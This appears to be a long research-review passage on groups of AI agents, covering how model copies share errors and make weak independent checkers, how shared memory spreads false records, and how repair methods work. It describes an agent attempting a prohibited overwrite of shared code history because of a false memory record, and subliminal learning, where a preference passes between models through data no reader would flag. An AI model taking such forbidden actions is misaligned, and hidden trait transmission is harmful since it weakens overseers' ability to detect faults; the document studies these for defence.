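Language models choose their words partly at random, but this may not create enough variation in what agents try. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to finish and a choice between two simulated servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In a test that began with every agent using the other server, agents running on two models made 1,152 decisions under ordinary instructions, and no agent tried the recovered server.

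Telling the agents that the server could recover changed this, but only if the report also made clear how old its information was. When it did, 58% of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried the server, compared with about 1% of each when the report was more compact. This suggests that exploration can depend as much on what an operator tells its agents about the world as on randomness.

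Once agents knew the server was working again, they crowded onto it. Nine agents had jobs left. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other server could take two, so a good split would finish eight. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number, with no instructions for using it. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
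|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The random numbers helped when agents in a group had different ones. When a whole group had the same number, its agents tended to respond in the same way. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and GPT-6 Luna almost did, so an operator would have to check that its model responds to such a cue. Spreading jobs across two servers is also much simpler than coming up with a different idea.

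Variety helps most when an operator needs one excellent result and can recognize it. March showed in a second model that as the number of competitors grows, the spread of an organization's results matters more to its chance of coming first, and the average matters less. The same applies to repeated attempts at one problem. If ten independent attempts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best will usually score about 75. If all ten are identical and score 60, the best is also 60. Even if varying the attempts lowered their average to 50, the best would still score about 65. For routine work, where every result counts equally, the lower average would make the varied attempts worse overall.

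### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

An operator can also forget selectively, by keeping records of what happened and discarding the conclusions drawn from them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested this design, which it calls anti-persistence. The agent stores a record of each task and its outcome. When a new task arrives, the agent can write itself guidance based on similar past tasks, and it discards that guidance afterwards. Ordinary systems keep such guidance as rules or skills.

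Discarding it is meant to prevent what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. An agent writes down a wrong rule and follows it in later tasks. The records of those tasks contain the mistaken actions, so an agent that draws lessons from them may write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. In March's terms, the code shapes the members' behavior and is then updated from that behavior.

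They tested the designs on household, shopping and science tasks, using three openly available models. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then faced new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded in 59.9% of tasks with anti-persistence, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone, and 49.3% with both records and rules. Adding rules to the records thus lowered the average success rate.

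A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance after using it.

| Model and task | Success when guidance was discarded | Success when guidance was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules worked better than keeping them every time, and the difference was much larger with Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models. A model stronger than both might write better rules and lose less by keeping them. The result also fits Liu's finding that agents did better when whoever wrote a note could go back to the full record instead of relying on earlier notes.

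The evidence that errors lead to more errors is much weaker than the evidence that keeping rules hurt performance. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules, by 55 percentage points in one setting. But agents may retrieve a rule and its descendants on harder tasks, which would make them all look harmful even if they weren't. Wang and colleagues accept that this comparison can't establish cause, and they don't report how many rules were in each group.

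The study also does not show that stored rules are bad in general. In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded on 23% without any skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. These differences amount to only five more successes with the correct skills and one fewer with the incorrect ones. On shopping tasks, having another model screen new rules before storing them raised a rules-only system's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to anti-persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. In the RELIC experiment, rules about reviewing and releasing work helped new software teams, which is another reason to be cautious about dismissing stored rules.

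### Four simulated firms

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, studied how memory affects an organization over a much longer simulated period. Ghosh ran four AI-run companies through nine eras from 1990 to 2040, and each company had to decide in every era what business to be in. AI personas wrote proposals, a critic called the Red Team attacked them, and a board decided. A judge then described what happened, scored the decision and added lessons to a playbook that the company had to consult in later eras.

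Three of the companies had playbooks with lessons about technology, markets or customers, and each changed its identity at all eight transitions between eras. The fourth company's playbook held only lessons about validation procedure, such as measuring a baseline and setting stopping conditions before a test begins. That company changed its identity at three of the eight transitions. It ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product.

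Ghosh concludes that the content of a memory shapes an organization's character. That is plausible, but these runs support it only weakly. They were not a controlled experiment, and the fourth company differed in more than its playbook. Its Red Team had a separate, lasting context and set numerical conditions for stopping in every era, which could have produced both the company's caution and the cautious lessons. The later runs probably had access to the first one's records. The same model played and judged the company in every run, and its training had already covered how most of the history turned out.

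A company can also change its identity without exploring successfully. Ghosh had told the companies to reinvent themselves, and the one that changed least received the highest average score for the historical eras. Even the companies that changed every time often stayed close to what they already had. In 1996 one of them considered ranking web pages by users' clicks, an idea the judge later connected with the most valuable business of the period. The board instead chose an electronic document exchange, which was closer to the company's existing assets, and ended the ranking research in 1998.

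## Why copies make the same mistakes

When an operator has one copy of a model check another's work, the check helps only if the second copy is right where the first was wrong. Counting how often the two agree doesn't measure this, because they can agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families (lines of related models, usually from one developer). Each model had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and gave the same wrong answer on 29. On another 22, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers.

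Accurate models often agree because they are often right, and that agreement is harmless. Agreement on a wrong answer is dangerous because anyone who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart. When models fail on the same cases but give different answers, their disagreement is at least a warning, though a vote can't produce the right answer because none of them gave it.

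Errors are correlated when models make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If Kohli's nine models had erred independently, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose n judges are equally accurate. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let σ² be the variance of that score and ρ the correlation between any two judges' scores. The variance of the n scores added together consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

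(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent judges, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be as informative as the panel, or its effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if ρ is 0 and as one vote if ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.4, they count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

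Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Hard questions explain some of the correlation, since any judge is more likely to get them wrong, but allowing for difficulty closed only 6.8% of the gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and what is hard for people may not be hard for models.

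Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under a standard statistical model of correlated errors, even an unlimited panel with the best possible way of combining answers keeps an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

Here ε is each model's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The symbol r is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, and it is usually higher than ρ. If every model is wrong 20% of the time, the unlimited panel is still wrong about 9% of the time when r is 0.4 and about 17% when r is 0.8.

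### What copies share and what can differ

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps and misconceptions from training. They also usually get similar instructions, because one operator writes them. Models from different developers share less, but much of their training data comes from the same public internet.

Copies can still differ in the words they sample, the contexts they work from, the tools they use and the memories they read. How much random sampling helps depends on the kind of error. For example, two models might each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first has a 70% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, while the second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority vote of nine attempts raises the first model's accuracy to 90% but leaves the second's at 70%.

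Real models seem closer to the consistent one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, nine samples of one model would be worth about 1.2 independent votes, and one sample from each of nine different models would be worth about 2.1.

Repeated sampling averages out slips, such as an arithmetic mistake that a model makes on one attempt in ten. But if the model makes the same mistake on most attempts, taking a majority vote makes that mistake more frequent. For example, if a model is right on 30% of its attempts at a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of nine attempts is right only 10% of the time.

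New information in a model's context can fix errors that repeated sampling can't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Several of the hardest questions depended on an official document that was missing from the prompt, or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. More attempts wouldn't supply the missing text, but adding it to the prompt might fix the errors. Tools can also provide new information. If a copy runs a program and it crashes, the crash is evidence that doesn't depend on the weights the copies share. A shared memory, however, can give every copy the same wrong information.

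Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding randomness left Kohli's panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. But Kohli made each change for all nine models at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each checker gets different instructions.

### Different models, same wrong answers

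Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

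However, models could choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict without having learned the same misconception. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even people who had never met would probably agree more often than chance. An accurate model also gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors may be concentrated on questions where one wrong option is especially attractive.

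Shared errors can matter even when each model is fairly good. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% were rejected by all of them. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but any whom the models misjudged would have had few other employers to try.

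The models in that comparison are now old. A June 2026 study by Chen covers 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%.

Chen points out that no pairwise measure can determine how often a whole group fails together. An example with three models, A, B and C, shows why.

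| Question | Wrong in one group | Wrong in another group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. The pairwise correlations are therefore identical, and the effective number of votes is three in both. In the left-hand group, at least one model has the right answer to every question, but a majority vote is right only on question 1. In the right-hand group, a majority vote gets three questions right, which is the best that any way of choosing among the models' answers could do. An operator therefore has to test the whole panel to know how it will perform.

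Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often agents all fail at the same task, because most of their work has no list of options. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the same models had to answer without seeing the options, they all got the same ten questions wrong.

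Some of these joint failures may be grading errors. A wrong answer key, or software that doesn't recognize a correct answer, makes every model appear to fail at once. Chen's best model scored only 83.6% on the mathematics problems, which is surprisingly low for 2026, and Chen had already corrected an earlier grading program that misread some models' answers. With only 17 joint failures, a few such errors would noticeably change the result.

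### Traits that pass between models with a common origin

Copies can become even more alike if an operator trains them on each other's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered one form of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls and has it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. The researcher then trains a "student", which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on the numbers alone. The student often comes to prefer owls too.

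This works best when the two models have a common origin, plausibly because the same weights influence both the numbers a model writes and the animal it prefers. Telling the teacher to love owls slightly changes its numbers. For a student with the same weights, an easy way to imitate those numbers is to change internally as the teacher did, which also gives it the preference. In a model with different weights, numbers and owls are connected differently, so imitating the numbers needn't affect the preference.

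Cloud and colleagues supported this with a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training a student on the teacher's output moves it toward the teacher if both started with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds evidence from models' internal activity. Shifting that activity toward a preference most reliably helped a model predict text it had written itself, and helped less with another model's text.

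A common origin isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in only some respects. They counted the runs in which a student favored the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and measured how much the preference increased in those runs.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
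|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Skills can pass between models this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students were trained on text written by a teacher that had learned to count letters. Students with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its comparison model, although it could learn the task when researchers trained it directly.

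It is less clear how easily this would happen by accident. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile and arises from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that this was only partly right. They trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time when they used the smallest add-on, and 3% of the time when they trained all its weights. But with far more data, training all the weights could also transfer the preference. Tang and colleagues likewise saw transfer in a small model without an add-on.

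Nief and colleagues also object that the preference often disappeared when the student's instructions differed from those used in training. One student named wolves about 50% of the time with its original instructions but 13% with none, close to the 9% it started from. So a preference passed on this way may not show up in every setting.

Subliminal learning requires training, so reading another copy's numbers doesn't change a copy's weights. But an operator who keeps improving its agents by training them on each other's work could spread a fault that nobody would find by reading the data.

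### Whether people do any better

People who learned from the same teachers and textbooks also make the same mistakes, so AI agents may have an old problem. The closest comparison comes from software, where Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In 1986 they had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

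In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by agents running on many models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would cause trouble for any reader, human or not. The experiment shows that shared failure isn't peculiar to AI, but it doesn't test whether copies of one model fail together more than classmates do.

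Two other comparisons suggest that people are more independent, though both probably exaggerate the difference. Kohli estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. For the human estimate, Kohli drew ten answers at random from everyone's pooled answers to each question, which erases any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across questions. Kohli also treated the majority answer of those same people as correct.

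Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different developers to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people. The range for people comes from earlier research that used different questions. This matters because a surprising event creates correlation on its own, since every sensible forecast will have been too low when something unlikely happens.

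Spiro also found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to go wrong in the same subject areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five areas). Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. It is plausible but unproven that agents err together more than people do, because no one has run a fair test, which would give new questions to people from one training program and to copies of one model. There is much better evidence that copies are poor independent checks on each other.

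### Mixing models

Even when models come from different developers, a simple vote among them can be less accurate than the best one alone. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, since the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

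Unequal ability is probably another cause. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote was much more accurate than a typical member, but weak models could outvote strong ones. Manrique and colleagues also stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. By itself, this doesn't show that the group had much untapped knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

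Chen separated the effect of the models' ability from that of their diversity. Across all combinations of three models from a pool of 15, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points worse than the best of the three on hard questions and 2 points worse on easier ones. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points, with a range from 1.0 to 5.0 depending on how Chen divided the data.

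Choosing models from different developers is a crude way to get diversity. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a larger drop in correlation may achieve little. If two checkers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

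p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. They will then both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In experiments that read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing checkers from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

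Diversity can still help if the operator chooses the combination well. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three from their 48 programs and let the majority decide. Single programs failed on average 387 times per million inputs, while groups of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program, presumably because two members had the same fault and outvoted the third.

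An operator with enough test questions can search directly for models that work well together. Turkmen and colleagues build a panel by adding whichever model contributes the most new information, so they may choose a weaker model over a stronger one because it makes different mistakes. On three sets of questions, these panels consistently beat panels of the most accurate models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to predict shared mistakes without an answer key. They collect models' responses to ordinary open-ended prompts and use file compression to measure how much structure two models' responses share. If two responses compress much better together than apart, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Pairs that differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong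 answers on unrelated tests. Panels of five chosen for such differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

Operators can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But the test won't catch two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

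## How a shared memory spreads and preserves mistakes

Agents that read the same memory can make the same mistake even when nothing in their weights would have led them to it. Suppose a company's payment software has a timing bug that occasionally charges a customer twice, and an automated test catches it about one time in three. An agent working on the software sees the test fail, runs it again, and sees it pass. It then writes in the shared memory that the payment tests fail at random and should be rerun until they pass.

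The next agent to see a failure retrieves the note, reruns the test, gets a pass and records that the advice worked. A month later the store contains ten such records, which look to an eleventh agent like solid support for ignoring the failure. But a rerun would usually have passed whether the cause was an unreliable test or a real bug, and none of the agents that followed the note looked for a bug, so the records barely help distinguish the two explanations.

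Ten records that agree can provide no more evidence than one. Suppose an agent that examines a failure is four times as likely to blame the test when the test is at fault as when the software is. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, one such verdict makes the odds 4 to 1 that the test is at fault. If ten agents examined the code independently and all blamed the test, the odds would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If nine of the ten repeated the first agent's note, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the effective number of votes is one.

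Using models from different developers doesn't prevent this. Differences between models help only when each model forms its own judgment, and nine of these agents adopted one they had read.

### Agents imitate what they retrieve

The cycle depends on agents doing roughly what their records show. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks and what it had done on them. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes.

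They compared four rules for what to store. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts close enough to the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

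Because the agents imitated stored attempts, two of the three scored lower when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new. The same imitation raised all three agents' scores when they stored only good attempts.

In the driving test, Xiong and colleagues also ran versions in which the agent retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each. Agents that stored every attempt fell further and further behind the version with correct paths, so their errors were compounding. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, and the effect may be smaller with today's more capable models.

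### A store that fills with its own errors

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, reduced the cycle to one agent and one fact, with no attacker. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, so the agent's training couldn't help, and made a false version of the figure that differed by one digit. The store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent saw eight records drawn at random and answered a plain question about the figure. The system then added the answer to the store as a new record and never deleted any records.

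Most stores ended either fairly clean or almost entirely false. In 220 runs with five models, false records took over 173 stores, 39 ended less than about 31% false, and eight ended in between. Many runs reached the highest possible share of false records, which was 99.4% because the one true record from the start always remained.

Simple arithmetic describes each step. Let f be the share of records that are false, n the number of records, and g the chance that the agent's next answer is false. Adding that answer changes f on average by

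(g − f) / (n + 1)

The share of false records in a store grows when the agent repeats the falsehood more often than it occurs there. The agents were more likely to repeat it the more often they saw it, which pushed stores toward being all false or all true. Only 7 of 220 runs with real models ended with between 35% and 50% of records false, compared with 113 of 300 runs in which Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin flip that came up false 30% of the time, whatever the store contained.

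A model's average tendency does not reliably predict how a single run will end. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the agent first saw eight records, seven of them false. In one run it answered correctly, and 7% of the store's records were false at the end. In the other it repeated the falsehood, and 99% were false at the end. Four of the five models initially repeated the falsehood less often than it occurred in the store, which should have lowered the share of false records on average, but false records still took over most of their stores. Chen and colleagues cannot fully explain this.

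Knowledge from training gives some protection. In a version with 36 real places and their capitals, models given eight false records repeated the false capital 71% of the time for places where their knowledge was weakest and 41% where it was strongest. Larger models did no better with the invented figure. False records took over in 85% of their stores, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though more capable models have appeared since.

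The experiment is harsher than most real work because the agent could look only in the store. Its result also applies only to stores that never lose a record. If a system can overwrite old entries, the share of errors may settle at an intermediate level.

### How much contamination is too much

Zewen Liu (2026) reports in *Memory Contagion* "no observed safe threshold" for biased records in an agent's memory. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the bias tested was a preference for long answers rather than a false claim. An evaluator with that preference chose which answers to store, and Liu measured how much those answers shifted the behavior of an agent that read them later.

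The lowest level of contamination tested was 20% of records, so the experiment can't show whether 1% or 5% would be harmless. At 20%, the effect was about an eighth as large as when every record was biased. The effect also appeared only in the oldest of the three models. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no effect, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it was tested in only one run. A second bias, toward citing authorities, did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs.

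The invented-company experiment gives better evidence that a small share of false records can take over a store, and that the outcome depends on how the system searches. When Chen and colleagues started with one false record in ten and drew records at random, false records took over in 53% of the stores. When the system retrieved the records most similar to the question, as many memory systems do, they took over in only 3%. But in stores that began with nine false records in ten, searching by similarity raised the share from about 90% to 100%. Similarity search kept returning the same eight records, so whichever version was more common at the start stayed more common.

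### Keeping false claims out

An operator could try to stop false claims before they enter the store. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for doing this. In each invented scenario, six agents spent six rounds reading their own sources and the shared store and proposing claims to add. A separate agent then answered questions using only the store.

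If the store contained one false belief and nothing that contradicted it, this last agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. An agent with another source to check would probably have done better. When the store contained both the false belief and a true one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%.

The table shows how many of the agents' false and true claims each rule admitted. It covers two of the four models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 5, the most capable.

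| Rule for admitting a claim | False, Qwen3.5-9B | True, Qwen3.5-9B | False, Claude Opus 5 | True, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it | 100% | 96% | 67% | 53% |
| A language model approves it | 100% | 100% | 47% | 44% |
| It has enough support after discounting apparent copies | 31% | 13% | 25% | 11% |
| A source labeled authoritative supports it and nothing contradicts it | 16% | 48% | 12% | 35% |

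Discounting copies kept out most false claims but even more of the true ones. Only the rule based on source labels admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones with both models, but it relied entirely on the labels being correct. When a reworded copy of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the agent that read the store repeated the claim in 70% of cases.

Li and colleagues also found a weaker self-confirming cycle than the payment example might suggest. When they stopped the Claude Opus 5 agents from reading the shared store, the agents made 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. Nearly all the false claims came from the agents' original sources, and reading the store mostly added agreement. This comparison used a rule that admitted every claim, so the extra agreement couldn't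 affect what entered the store. It might under a rule that counts supporters, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

Another approach admits a claim only if the agent gives it consistently when asked several times. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports a test in which such a filter cut the share of false records from 50% to under 3%. Chen and colleagues tried a similar filter on stores that began mostly false, and the stores ended 99.3% false with every model. Because the falsehood was in the majority, the filter admitted it and rejected the correction. This kind of filter is therefore most useful while a store is still mostly right.

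### Mistakes that outlast their authors

Human organizations preserve mistakes too. A clinic might keep asking patients for a form long after the insurer that wanted it has closed, because the step is in the written procedure and the person who knew the reason has left. People also forget where they learned things. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites psychology research on the "sleeper effect", in which a claim from an unreliable source keeps its influence after people have forgotten the source. A note with no author or date can mislead in the same way, because its readers can't tell whether it came from a reliable source.

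Groups of agents can also be slow to give up a belief. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it was harder to remove an established belief from a population of agents than to prevent it from becoming established.

An error can survive in memory after it stops appearing in an agent's answers. Using two small models, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false answer in each of about 120 conversations and followed it for 12 turns. In one model, the false answer made the same error 58 percentage points more common in the next reply but only 4 points more common 12 turns later. Direct questions about the fact could still produce the error after it had mostly disappeared from ordinary replies.

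A memory that the model rewrote after every turn gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange as a separate entry kept it. The handoff experiments showed that repeated rewriting loses useful details, but it can also remove mistakes.

The biggest difference between agents and an office is how fast a mistake spreads. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests of MemClaw, a commercial memory service, other agents could typically retrieve a new record 0.83 seconds after it was written. A bad habit in an office spreads more slowly, and some colleagues will doubt it or have experience that contradicts it. A thousand agents could follow the note about the payment tests before anyone looked at it.

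Exact copying removes another safeguard. People often garble a story or leave out parts of it, but every agent that retrieves a note gets the same words. If an operator has exported the store to another team, correcting the original leaves the mistake in the copy. But if a correction gets into every store that needs it, it can spread as fast as an error, without the operator retraining any agents.

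### Tracing a claim and checking it early

Provenance is the record of a claim's source and what it was derived from. If somebody finds the payment bug, good provenance would let them trace the nine records that depend on the first note. Such tracing has worked in MemClaw, where Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and could follow every chain back to its start with the right author at each step.

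That requires someone to record the connections. The Qwen agents in the admission study never declared that a claim came from the shared store. A system can log what each agent retrieved, but the log doesn't show which of those records, if any, the agent repeated.

Even perfect provenance can't establish that a claim is true. Li and colleagues tested a rule that used complete information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy, including copies of true claims. Among independently supported claims, it accepted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. Chen and colleagues likewise found that marking where records came from made no difference unless the marks were related to whether the records were true.

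Fresh observation can break the cycle, and it helps most when it comes early. Chen and colleagues made 15 of the 150 new records true and changed when those 15 arrived. False records took over in 20% of the stores when the true ones came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. With 45 true records, the figure was 7% if they came first and still 47% if they came last. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the schedules with 15 true records ranked in the same order in a larger test with 220 runs each.

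A record added early, while the store is small, makes up a larger share of it and influences more of the answers that follow. An operator who can check only some records should therefore check new lessons before other agents build on them. In the payment example, someone would have to look at whether a customer had been charged twice, since rerunning the test wouldn't count as a check.

### Deleting a false record or correcting it

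*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting false records from the store with correcting them, on 150 coding tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, a stored record wrongly described a shared branch of the code as unprotected, and the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history, which the project prohibited.

| State of the record | Tasks handled correctly | Tasks with an unsafe action |
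|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| False, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deletion prevented most of the unsafe actions but left agents without information they needed. Asking a person to approve each action prevented all the unsafe ones, but the agents handled only 36.0% of tasks correctly. Telling agents to check their workspace for current information raised the success rate to only 42.0%, partly because they didn't always check.

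Before an agent takes an action that would change something, StateWise removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, StateWise checks that record against the current files and settings or asks the developer. It then writes any correction to the store, keeps the old version for reference, and has the agent make a new plan. Agents with StateWise did better than agents whose record was correct from the start, probably because the checks also caught other problems.

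Correcting a false record also helped with later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, agents that kept only their stored memory between tasks completed 92.7% of the later ones correctly when the record had been repaired and 1.0% when it had not. But each task had a single planted error and a simulated developer who could answer questions about it. Real memory stores may contain several errors that support each other, and checking each important record requires extra planning runs.

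Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in ordinary work. Peng and colleagues examined 100 coding sessions with real users and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept using old information after evidence against it appeared. The count is rough because a language model picked out the cases.

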